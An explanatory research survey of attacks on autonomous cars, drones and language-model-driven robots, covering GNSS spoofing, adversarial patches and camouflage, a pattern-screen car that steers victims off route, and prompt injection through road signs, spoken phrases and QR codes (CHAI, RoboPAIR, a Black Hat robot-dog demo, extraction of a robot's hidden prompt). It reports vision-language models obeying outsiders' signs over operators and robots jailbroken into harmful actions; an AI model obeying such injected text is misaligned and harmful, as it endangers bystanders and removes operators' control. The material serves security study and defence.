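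The attacker must know the target car's position in real time to within centimetres, but does not need its source code. Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker uses a following car with its own lidar and precise positioning, and can make the target's receiver report a normal level of uncertainty. When they tripled the expected errors in the false position, the attack's success rate fell to 84.3% for making the target drive off the road and 74.2% for making it enter the oncoming lane.

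The researchers replayed recorded drives, and then ran the full Apollo software in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. Cost and the laws on GPS spoofing kept them from using a real car. Five of the six recordings lacked the necessary map, so they substituted perfect lidar positions, which made the attack harder. Apollo's was the only production-grade system they could test. The study is good evidence of a weakness in this kind of filter, but little evidence of how vulnerable a Waymo car is in 2026.

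Shen and colleagues suggest checking the car's position against lane markings seen by a camera, which neither Apollo nor Autoware did at the time. Even if the car detected every attack, it would still lack a reliable position, and it might stop in a motorway lane because it could not locate the hard shoulder.

### Interference near conflicts in 2025 and 2026

Most interference now comes from armed forces trying to stop drones and missiles. IATA calls military bodies the largest source of deliberate, debilitating interference with civil aviation. Aircraft recorded 30.9 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2022, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The rate barely rose between 2024 and 2025, but it covers only loss of signal, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for this data. Incident reports compiled by IATA (2026) show jamming up 67% and spoofing up 193% between 2023 and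 2025.

Benoit Figuet of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, quoted by Hunt, says around 900 flights a day experience interference. The Middle East, the Black Sea and the Baltic are the worst affected regions. Latvia's air traffic service counted 26 cases in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025. In January 2026 it counted 73, down from 176 in January 2025 (Jauns.lv, *Janvārī ievērojami sarucis GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā*, 2026).

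Interference has also spread beyond the usual areas. On 9 November 2026, aircraft over the North Sea lost GPS for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) gives an early count of around 50 aircraft. Antena 3's *Incidente periculoase deasupra Mării Nordului* reports that a later analysis found 140. A Russian convoy was suspected, but the analysis neither identified it as the source nor ruled it out.

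A false position can spread through an aircraft's systems. Hunt describes maps that shift by miles, wrong clocks, and terrain alarms that sound "pull up" when the aircraft is already at a safe altitude. Some crews switch the alarms off, which removes protection against real terrain. IATA says receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover.

Pilots can usually manage without GPS by using inertial navigation, ground beacons and help from controllers, but not always. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny and failed twice to land in fog. It later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 people. Vladimir Putin has said Russian air-defence missiles caused the crash. Figuet and Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, think the aircraft would probably have landed earlier without the interference. NPR's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating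 new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a medical aircraft crashed into mountains in New Mexico after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS. The order of events alone doesn't show that the jamming caused the crash.

Drones have fewer alternatives to satellite navigation and no pilot aboard. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that, according to Lithuania, Russia has steered Ukrainian drones onto allied territory. *Bruiaj masiv al GPS-ului de-a lungul întregului Flanc Estic al NATO* (Antena 3, 2026) explains that false signals can make such drones miscalculate their position and stray towards the Baltic states and Finland. But a drone's arrival in the wrong country does not show whether someone chose that destination or only disrupted its navigation.

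### From radio to cameras

Near a front line, a drone can lose both its satellite signals and the radio link to its pilot. An optical fibre trailing behind the drone can replace the link, but does not supply a position. Inertial sensors need no radio, but their errors accumulate. A constant error a in measured acceleration produces a position error of

½ × a × t²

after t seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, becomes 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

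Cameras can limit this drift. Visual odometry estimates the drone's path from successive frames, much as optical flow does. Small errors still add up, so the drone also needs to get a new absolute position by comparing its view with stored aerial images or a map. Neural networks are useful for this comparison because the same field looks different in summer and winter. Armed forces are adding AI so that drones can navigate, and even select targets, without radio links, according to *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* (Gaur, 2026).

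The drone then depends on a trained model, up-to-date images and a clear view of recognisable ground. Fog, open water, fresh snow or a destroyed town can leave it lost even without an attack. A wrong match can be worse than no match, because if the network matches the wrong village and outputs a small variance, the Kalman filter will give the false position a lot of weight.

Visual navigation still makes large-scale attacks harder. One jammer can affect every receiver across a wide area, whereas an attacker who wants to deceive a camera has to change what it sees, for instance with patterns that mislead a tracking drone. A drone that uses both cameras and satellites can also compare the positions it gets from each, so an attacker would have to deceive both consistently.

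### What Galileo's authentication checks

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver verify the data in a satellite's message, including the orbit and clock information. The satellite sends the data with a short tag, which Galileo calculates from the data and a secret key. Galileo broadcasts the key later, when a forger can no longer use it. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain whose first key carries Galileo's digital signature, then recalculates the tag and compares it with the one it received. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) requires receivers to verify at least 40 tag bits, so a random guess would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

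Galileo's OSNMA service became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must record driving times with a tachograph that supports it. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that OSNMA does not yet authenticate GPS data, though the EU plans to add this. The service definition restricts OSNMA to uses that do not affect human safety, unless a certified or otherwise approved system complements it, so a robotaxi cannot rely on OSNMA alone.

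OSNMA can't stop jamming, because a receiver can only authenticate a signal it receives. An attacker might jam Galileo to make a receiver fall back on unauthenticated GPS, if the receiver's manufacturer allows this fallback.

OSNMA also does not prevent replay attacks. A valid tag shows that Galileo produced the message, but OSNMA does not authenticate the arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly later with every tag intact. If the delay is the same for all satellites, the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's recording antenna. Using a different delay for each satellite can produce other positions. A receiver with an independent clock can reject messages that are many seconds old, but a delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the measured distance. OSNMA still makes spoofing harder,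 because the attacker can no longer invent the whole signal in advance.

Galileo is preparing a Signal Authentication Service to authenticate distance measurements as well. The service encrypts the ranging code on one of Galileo's signals, and receivers check their measurements using files from the internet. Tests with encrypted signals began in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025), and in July 2026 the centre still described the service as a future addition. The service will not work in real time, so a moving car would detect a false distance only some time after receiving it.

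## Objects and markings that mislead perception models

Drones that navigate by camera and cars that read road signs need neural networks to interpret their images. The network can misinterpret a scene that the camera has recorded accurately, so an attacker can cause an error without sending the sensor a false signal. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. On a road, the alteration may be a sticker, a painted marking or the paint on another car, and it keeps working after the attacker has left.

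### How an attacker calculates the pattern

Engineers train a network by adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the correct one. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pattern to increase the loss. Since the attacker can't control where the camera will be or how the light will fall, the pattern has to work on average:

maximise over δ: E[ L( f( A(x, δ, t) ), y ) ] − w × V(δ)

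with δ inside the area M and made only of colours in P

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The pattern, as a colour for each of its pixels |
| x | A picture of the scene without the pattern |
| t | One random set of viewing conditions: angle, distance and lighting |
| A(x, δ, t) | The picture with the pattern added, as it would look under t |
| f | The perception model |
| y | The correct output, such as "stop sign" |
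| L | The loss, which grows as the output moves away from y |
| E | The average over many scenes x and conditions t |
| V(δ) | The total colour difference between neighbouring pixels |
| w | How heavily that difference counts against the pattern |
| M, P | The part of the object the pattern may cover, and the colours a printer can reproduce |

An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, then repeats both steps many times with new scenes and conditions. To get a particular wrong output, the attacker replaces the correct output y with that wrong output and minimises the loss instead.

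The average E makes the pattern usable outdoors. In *FlyTrap*, a study of camera drones, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) randomly tilted and rotated the simulated pattern and varied its brightness, contrast and colour. The term V(δ) favours smooth areas over fine grain, which a distant camera would blur. Some researchers also subtract a penalty for colours that printers reproduce badly, according to *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

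An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters can design the pattern using another model and hope that it also fools the target. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, used a flat picture on the road that looks like a solid object only from an approaching car's camera. They searched for the best viewing distance, width and height with an old detector, YOLOv2. In simulation, the picture then fooled four other detectors that were not part of the search.

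The formula covers only single images. It leaves out speed, braking distance and earlier frames, so a pattern can score very well and still have little effect on a car.

### From altered stop signs to painted cars

The best-known early example is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers, which Eykholt and colleagues designed to make a classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). The classifier made this error in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car. A person was driving the car, and the classifier had no control over it.

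Drivers and road crews can easily spot stickers across a sign's lettering. Ji and colleagues instead placed their patches only on the rim and matched them to its colour and texture. Their best success rate, again against classifiers, was 90%.

Attackers can affect the steering more directly by misleading a car about lane markings. Lane-centring software corrects the steering continuously, so an error in the perceived lane affects the wheels almost at once. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), summarised in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Sato, Shen and colleagues designed road patches that resemble dirt. The patches made automated lane-centring software steer out of the lane within a driver's reaction time, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*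 (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026). Another team used only three white dots on the road, which cars followed into the opposite lane as if they were part of a marking.

An object's shape, like its colour, can mislead perception models. Cao and colleagues 3D-printed a traffic cone that looked broken, and neither the camera nor the lidar software recognised it, so the car hit it. Printing a solid object is a simple way to produce matching false evidence in two sensors, because both observe the same object.

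Recent research targets cars that combine several cameras. Their software converts the pictures into one grid seen from above, called a bird's-eye view, and finds other vehicles in that grid. A small patch is a poor way to attack this, since it disappears from view as the angle changes. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered a whole car with a calculated pattern. They minimised

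average of | B(with car) − B(without car) | over grid cells near the car

where B stands for the numbers the model computes for each cell. If the difference falls to zero, the model has nothing from which to detect the car.

The researchers had to limit the average to nearby cells because the car affects only about 3% of the grid. When they averaged over the whole grid, average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for finding vehicles correctly) fell only from 0.618 to 0.612. With the limit, it fell to 0.191. Both results come from simulation.

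Lyu and colleagues also printed the pattern, stuck it to a full-size Audi and photographed it with six cameras. Three models not used to design the pattern missed the car in 51.18% of the cases in which they had detected it with normal paint. An earlier camouflage achieved between 29% and 43% in similar tests. The team counted a detection only if the model's box overlapped the true one by at least 50%, so a box with less overlap counted as a miss even though a car might well brake for it. The team did not connect the detector to a vehicle. Each pattern fits only the body shape it was made for.

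The motive is also less obvious than with a sign, because anyone who hides their own moving car from robotaxis risks being hit by one. Hiding a parked vehicle with nobody inside is more plausible.

### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

Many camera drones can follow a chosen person at a steady distance. Some US police departments use them to track people, and stalkers could do the same. Most judge the distance from the size of the person in the picture:

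p = f × s / d

where p is the person's length in pixels, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, s is the person's real length and d is the distance. When the box around the person shrinks, the software infers that the person is moving away and flies the drone forward.

Xie and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella, which the person opens and points at the drone. The tracking network then draws its box around a small part of the umbrella. The drone flies forward until that box is as long as the person was originally:

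new distance = old distance × (umbrella length / person length) × r

where r is the length of the false box as a fraction of the umbrella's length. Suppose a drone is following from 10 metres, the umbrella is 0.7 times as long as the person, and r is 0.3. The drone will come to 10 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 2.1 metres. At that distance somebody can catch it with a net.

A pattern that worked only at 10 metres would lose its effect halfway through the approach, so the researchers simulated the approach and optimised the pattern over a series of increasingly close pictures. They also made the false box shrink gradually and keep a person's proportions, so that software checking for sudden jumps or odd shapes would interpret the box as a person walking away.

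The researchers ran closed-loop tests of the attack on a drone they had built themselves, with full knowledge of its tracking network, and on three commercial drones whose software they had not seen: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. Every test flight of their own drone brought it close enough for capture, sensor interference or a collision. The attack also worked on the commercial drones, which were caught or crashed in demonstrations.

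The attack works so well partly because these drones estimate distance from a single quantity, which the umbrella changes. A car can usually check its camera data against lidar, radar or a map. A drone with a laser rangefinder could also detect that its target was two metres away, if its software compared the two distance estimates.

Having the drone captured is worse for the operator than losing track of the target. The operator can select the person again, but a captured drone is gone, and its flight logs may identify the pilot. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the umbrella is a defence for someone followed by a stalker's drone. Their work covers drones that follow from within 20 metres, the usual range for consumer models.

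### Why a hidden sign may still stop the car

A car doesn't have to detect a stop sign at the greatest possible distance, only in time to stop. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = v × delay + v² / (2 × a)

where v is the speed, the delay is the time before braking begins and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres a second. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car covers 6.9 metres before it brakes and 16.1 metres while braking, or about 23 metres in all.

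Suppose a pattern hides the sign at 60 metres but stops working at 30. A study that counted the pictures in which the model missed the sign might report that the attack succeeded for half the approach, but the car would still have 7 metres more than it needed to stop at the line.

The same pattern could be dangerous on another road. At 80 km/h the car needs 52 metres to stop, and on a slippery surface that limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 39 metres even at 50 km/h. In either case, recognising the sign at 30 metres is too late. A sticker's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the car's speed and the distances at which the sticker worked.

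In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested published attacks for hiding stop signs against complete driving systems. None of the attacks made the car run the sign, though Nguyen and colleagues note that some hid it from the detector more than 70% of the time.

One cause was the mix of pictures used in the optimisation. A sign's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign that is 20 pixels wide at 60 metres is 52 pixels wide at 23 metres and 200 at 6 metres. The stretch from 60 to 23 metres, where the car can still stop in time, makes up 69% of the approach from 60 to 6 metres but only 18% of the range of widths. An attacker who samples all widths equally will therefore optimise mostly for views that are too close for the car to stop in time.

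The earlier attacks also ignored how the vehicle brakes and how the rest of its software works. When Wang and colleagues included both and corrected the mix of sign sizes, the rate at which cars ran the sign rose by about 70%. The weakness therefore lay more in the design of the earlier attacks than in the idea of hiding a sign. An attacker who knows how the car works can target the distances at which failing to detect the sign would keep it from stopping in time.

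### How tracking and memory dilute an attack

Driving software rarely acts on a single camera frame. A tracker links detections from successive frames, usually accepts an object after several matching detections, and keeps tracking it for a while if the detections stop. If a sign was detected before an adversarial pattern took effect, the attacker must keep it hidden for longer than the tracker retains it.

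At 50 km/h, a car takes 2.7 seconds to go from 60 to 23 metres from the sign. A detector that processes ten pictures a second processes about 27 in that time. If the pattern hides the sign in 95% of pictures, and each picture is independent, the chance of hiding it in all 27 is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. At 70% per picture, the chance is roughly one in 15,000.

Successive pictures on a real drive are not independent. A pattern that works at 40 metres will probably also work at 39, so the attacker's true chances are better than in the example. A tracker that waits for several detections in a row also helps the attacker, because a single detection is not enough to defeat the attack. The example still shows why a high success rate per picture can lead to a low success rate per drive.

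Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on the sign recognition systems in cars on sale today. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they didn't carry over reliably to other systems, so overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had suggested. The researchers identified spatial memory as a likely major cause. Once a system has recognised a sign, it stores the sign by location and keeps it in memory even if it later fails to detect it.

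When a vehicle remembers the signs it has recognised, an attacker can hide a real sign only by preventing recognition throughout the approach. But memory also makes fake signs more effective, because a false speed limit that deceives the system once stays in memory. Designers who lengthen the memory to protect real signs therefore also make false ones last longer.

False objects can also cause harm when they are detected late. In Shuvo and Hossain's simulation, the picture on the road began to deceive detectors at about 10 metres and did so in every camera image by the time the car was 7 metres away. A car at 50 km/h could not stop in that distance. It would probably brake hard for no reason, mainly endangering whoever was behind it. However, the success rate covers only the detector's output, and a lidar would measure a flat road where the camera software reported a vehicle.

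An attacker can also target the tracker. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe *SlowTrack*, an attack that fills the picture with false boxes. The tracker takes so long to match them all that the car reacts late, and the attack caused crashes in 95% of cases. The attacker needs access to the picture inside the car's software, so a sticker alone is not enough.

### Failure chains from model error to collision

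The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues follows each attack from the altered input to the vehicle's behaviour. In a typical attack, a patch changes the picture, the model outputs the wrong steering angle, the control software follows it, and the car leaves the road. The attack fails if any later stage rejects or outweighs the error.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a model error for its physical consequence, such as reversing the sign of the steering angle in a bend. In an untargeted attack, the attacker causes any error they can and then finds out what the car does. Targeted attacks are more effective but require more knowledge of the vehicle.

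Of 9,748 papers published between January 2017 and January 2024, only 21 qualified for the review, 18 on cars and three on drones. Most of the experiments ran in simulation, and only one paper reported a collision with a pedestrian. The studies usually assumed an attacker who knew everything about the model but little about the system around it. Only four assumed no inside knowledge of the model.

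Attacks on vehicles with several kinds of sensor were about as common as attacks on vehicles with one, so sensor fusion doesn't rule out attacks. But almost all the attacks on multi-sensor vehicles needed full knowledge of the model, which an outsider may find hard to get for a commercial robotaxi.

These 21 papers are useful for learning how attacks work, but not for estimating how often attacks succeed, because they include only successes. The team excluded papers that ran an attack on a vehicle but reported no vehicle failure, as well as papers that tested only recorded data. The team also notes that hardly anyone has studied why so many errors fail to spread.

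Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the chain on real, small research cars that follow a track using one camera. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. The table shows the average change in steering, in the software's own units, and the effect on the number of images processed per second.

| Attack | Where the attacker acts | Steering change | Frame rate |
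|---|---|---|---|
| False lane lines from a projector | On the track | 0.27 | Changed by 4.0% |
| Adversarial pixels calculated during the drive | Inside the software | 0.42 | Fell by 68.5% |
| Replaced steering target | Inside the software | 0.72 | Changed by 0.3% |
| Dropped pictures | Inside the software | Below 0.1 | Fell by 74.8% |

Only the projected lines are a physical attack. The other three attacks require the attacker to have already broken into the car. With that access, replacing the steering target had more than twice the effect of the projected lines. The adversarial pixels drastically slowed the car's computer, because it had to calculate them while the car was driving.

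The cars travelled at 1 to 2 metres a second and had no second sensor to check the camera against. At 2 metres a second, with the delay and braking used above, a car stops within 1.3 metres. The tests confirm that a false marking can make a physical car steer wrongly, but the cars were too slow to reproduce the problem of recognising a sign too late at road speed.

### Redirecting a car instead of crashing it

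Some attackers may want to redirect a car without damaging it. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who wants to bring a passenger or a cash transport to a place the attacker chooses. In their attack, JackZebra, a car with a screen on its back drives in front of the victim's car and displays patterns that influence the victim's steering.

The team prepared patterns for five steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right. They used a stricter version of the optimisation described earlier, looking for a pattern that works in the worst conditions instead of on average:

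minimise over δ the maximum over b and s of: L( f( A(x + b, δ), u + s ), y′ )

Here b is a small change to the background, u is the victim's navigation data, s is a small change to that data, and y′ is the steering output the attacker wants. The procedure repeatedly finds harder conditions and improves the pattern until it works in them.

A rear camera on the attacker's car measures how far the victim has strayed from the attacker's route. The software then selects the pattern that should correct the deviation, much as a steering controller would. The attacker doesn't need the victim's planned route or live data from the victim's software. At a red light, the screen switches the pattern off so that the victim stops as usual.

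The researchers tested this on 39 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with two driving models that rely on a front camera. One, SimLingo, also uses a language model. The attack brought the car within six metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of the 39 routes with each model.

| Junctions on the route | SimLingo redirected | TCP redirected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
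| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The attack succeeded less often on longer routes because the victim car's navigation kept trying to return to its original route. Some failures were simulator crashes, and others occurred when traffic lights or narrow streets separated the two cars. In tests of one route under 14 combinations of weather and light, the victim followed the attacker's route completely in 11. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two of the other three, and a low sun changed the pattern's colours in the third.

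The redirected cars looked normal from outside. They ran no red lights, and they braked hard less often than cars driving the same routes without an attack, because the attacker's car kept a steady pace in front. However, they failed to make a complete second stop at two of five stop signs.

A filter that smooths suspicious areas of the picture reduced the attack's success on one-junction routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. In four of the five failures, the car covered 98% or 99% of the attacker's route before drifting away, so the passenger would still have ended up close to the attacker's destination. Sun and colleagues did not test certified defences, which guarantee a correct output against any patch up to a given size.

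Both driving models are open research systems whose parameters the attacker could obtain. The team also tried patterns from one version of TCP on two other versions, and the car completed the attacker's route in six of eight cases. Because these versions are closely related, this is weak evidence about whether the patterns would work on a commercial system with a different design. The paper reports no run in which the attacker's car drove ahead with a blank screen, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the patterns and how much from any tendency to follow the vehicle in front.

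The physical test was much more modest than the simulation. A small model car, programmed to go straight, drove indoors behind another model car with a phone on its back. In one setting, the left pattern turned the steering by an average of 20.5 degrees and the right pattern by 13.1 degrees the other way. This is good evidence that the patterns can steer a car, but the team did not divert a real vehicle from its route.

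This kind of attack could pass safety checks that look for collisions and traffic offences. Waymo's hard backstop, for instance, would probably not reject a legal turn into the wrong street. A simple comparison of the car's position with its intended route would reveal the diversion at the first wrong junction. Sun and colleagues recommend checks of this kind using maps, satellite positions and inertial sensors. The software would also have to stop relying on the camera when the check found a mismatch. An attacker who could also spoof the satellite position might delay detection.

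## Signs, speech and objects that redirect robots run by language models

The JackZebra attack required calculated patterns to shift a car's steering. If a vision-language model chooses the vehicle's actions, an attacker may be able to write the desired action on a sign instead. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text that an outsider placed in its input as an instruction. Such text reaches chatbots through web pages and documents, and can reach a robot through anything its camera or microphone picks up.

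### How a sign becomes a command

Suppose a drone over a city develops a fault and has to land on one of two roofs. The right-hand roof is empty, while the left-hand one is crowded and someone has put up a sign there labelling it safe. The drone sends a vision-language model a camera frame and the operator's prompt to choose the roof without people or obstacles.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe this kind of model with one equation:

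answer = L( V(image), T(prompt) )

The vision encoder V converts the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and T converts the words of the prompt into vectors of the same kind. The language model L processes both together, so it can connect the word "roof" with the part of the picture that shows a roof.

| Stage | What happens in the example | What the sign counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frame | The camera records both roofs correctly | An object in the scene |
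| Vision encoder | V converts the picture, including the lettering, into vectors | Text with no record of who wrote it |
| Language model | L combines the sign's claim with the operator's question and answers "left" | Possibly an instruction, with as much authority as the operator's |
| Flight software | Conventional code turns "left" into a course and lands the drone | Nothing, because only the answer reaches this stage |

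The language model can confuse a sign's words with the operator's instructions. The operator's words reach the model by a different route, and training can teach it to give them more weight, but no code enforces this learned tendency. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it can probably never rule out prompt injection completely, because language models can't reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

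An ordinary traffic-sign recogniser can only output sign types from a fixed list, so nobody can use it to give the car a new order, though stickers may make it misread a stop sign.

A robot can't ignore all text. Road workers direct traffic with handheld signs, and Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already struggle with them. Filtering text out of the images would stop the robot from reading, which is one of the reasons engineers added the language model. Accepting instructions only from authenticated people might work in a household, where the robot's owner can list everyone who may give orders, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the software has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate, given the machine's state, surroundings and task.

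### CHAI's signs against drones and driving models

The attack in *CHAI* assumes that the attacker can't touch the robot or its software, but can send queries to the same model and knows the operator's prompt. A second language model proposes short phrases and receives feedback on which ones worked. A search procedure then adjusts the wording and appearance of the sign together:

maximise over π: the number of images Iᵢ for which f( p, g(Iᵢ, π) ) = the attacker's chosen answer

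Here π stands for the sign's words and appearance, g adds the sign to an image, p is the operator's prompt and f is the complete model. The sign has to work on many images because the attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will record. When the team optimised a separate sign for each landing image, success rose to 84% on those images but was only 48% on new ones.

Burbano and colleagues tested three systems, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public parameters. The first was the emergency landing system. The second, DriveLM, is a driving model that answers questions about six camera images before it chooses an action. The third, CloudTrack, searches a drone's video for a vehicle that matches a description. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer on images the team had not used to design the signs.

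| System and attacker's goal | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing: choose the crowded roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM: choose an unsafe action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack: identify a civilian car as a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL's results overstate the effect of the signs, because the model often gave the wrong answer without one. In DriveLM, the sign made that answer only 18 percentage points more common. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better reading of text.

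The Decoder reports success rates of 68.1% for unsafe drone landings and 81.8% for DriveLM, which both appear in the paper's introduction. The paper's results table has the same figure for DriveLM but gives 72.8% for landings, measured with GPT-4o on the images used to design the sign. For CloudTrack, the introduction gives a rate of up to 95.5%, while the table gives 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL.

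These tests involve more than one kind of mistake. In the CloudTrack test, the attacker put a police department's name on an ordinary car, a false claim about the car that might fool a human officer too. In the DriveLM test, a stranger used a sign to tell the car to turn or drive on while pedestrians were crossing, and the model chose that action. The DriveLM test is the only one in which the model clearly treated an outsider as having the authority to command the vehicle.

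The choice of words mattered more than the sign's appearance. In the landing task, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 6.3% of the time with poorly chosen words and an optimised appearance, 25.5% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 72.8% with both optimised. A hastily written sign would therefore usually fail in this task. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also redirected DriveLM in the examples shown, which could help an attacker hide the message from people nearby.

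The team also ran a closed-loop landing test in AirSim, a drone simulator. The drone landed on the safer roof every time when there was no sign, but on the hazardous one in 92% of runs with the sign. These runs all repeated the same flight towards the same two roofs, so the 92% measures how consistently the sign worked in one place, and the result might be very different in another city.

For the physical test, the researchers placed printed signs in front of a small research car in a hallway, where another small vehicle blocked the way. GPT-4o's answer was to drive on in 88% of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle, 93% when it was at the side, and 4% when there was no sign. For InternVL, the figures were 54%, 42% and 17%. These percentages count the models' answers to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions.

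In one case GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the car might hit something, then gave the sign as a reason to think that driving forward was safe. The model had detected the obstacle, so better detection alone would not have prevented the mistake. A braking system that reacted to obstacles without input from the language model could have prevented a collision.

### What protects commercial cars

DriveLM is a research model, so its results don't apply directly to cars in commercial service. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, asked people in the industry about the attack in February 2026. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said no production car was yet controlled solely by a vision-language model. Mobileye, which supplies self-driving systems to carmakers, said the attack would matter only if a car relied on one such model for all its sensing and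 control. Neither reply included test results.

Mobileye combines several models and, in one example, takes a majority vote between camera, radar and lidar on whether to brake. This should work well against a sign that tells a car to drive into something, since radar and lidar can detect the obstacle. It would help much less if the sign sent the car the wrong way down an empty street. Mobileye's maps could help in that case, because the system gives less weight to a new sign that other drivers have not followed. But the system could also give too little weight to a genuine sign that road workers have just put up, because few drivers have had time to follow it.

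To redirect a car that uses Waymo's design, a misleading sign would have to change the vision-language branch's hints enough to alter the trajectory, and the new trajectory would still have to pass the hard backstop. The most likely result would be a legal but wrong turn, as with JackZebra.

The risk will probably grow as companies give these models more control. Alvaro Cardenas, a researcher on *CHAI*, expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots, particularly those that interact with people (UC Santa Cruz, *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots*, 2026).

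### Harmful requests and overheard commands

Several companies connected robots to language models early on so that people could talk to the robots. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* lists Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, which worked as a tour guide, along with Figure's humanoids and Unitree's robot dog Go2.

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) examined whether robots controlled by language models would carry out harmful requests. It introduced RoboPAIR, an automated attack that searches for jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model does something it would normally refuse. The researchers tested the Go2 and the Jackal, a small wheeled robot, on the same set of harmful tasks. The Go2 generally refused when asked directly to enter a forbidden zone, but simple jailbreaks often made it go in.

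The researchers also extracted the full hidden prompt that Unitree wrote for the Go2's language model. This makes it more believable that an attacker would know this kind of prompt, as *CHAI* assumes.

A jailbreak differs from prompt injection in who makes the request. The person jailbreaking a robot may be its owner and entitled to give it other orders. Checking the person's identity would not help, so defences such as RoboGuard check the robot's plan against safety rules before it moves. In prompt injection, whoever gives the order has no authority over the robot, and even a harmless order can be an attack if it interrupts the robot's work.

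A demonstration at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026 used the Go2 again, with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that a team called BT6 ran the robot with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. The team supplied input only through the robot's standard camera and microphone, and did not steal credentials or alter the firmware. Phrases spoken nearby could make the robot choose more aggressive behaviour. In another test, a QR code contained instructions to find a person by an item of clothing, run up and jump.

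BT6 describes three kinds of failure. In the first, an outside instruction makes the robot move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety requirements. In the second, the attacker replaces the operator as the source of commands. In the third, what the robot has already heard or seen makes it ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands. The third is the most worrying because the operator's order to stop may be one of those commands, so an emergency stop has to bypass the language model.

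Antipov's demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but the account gives no success rates. The demonstration also shows that attackers can sometimes use dangerous functions already built into a robot. BT6 found that the Go2's firmware contains a skill for attacking people and a command that switches off obstacle avoidance. Prompt injection can also give an attacker root access to a Unitree robot, according to *Skynet Starter Kit* from the Chaos Communication Congress.

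An attacker may only want a robot to stop. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short phrases that sounded like safety warnings into a robot's audio input. The robot's model stopped or disrupted the task because the phrases resembled genuine alerts, so the attack needed no jailbreak. They tested four vision-language models with seven defences that only added instructions to the prompt, and found that these defences involve trade-offs. For instance, a robot that distrusts shouted warnings may ignore a bystander who has seen a child in its path.

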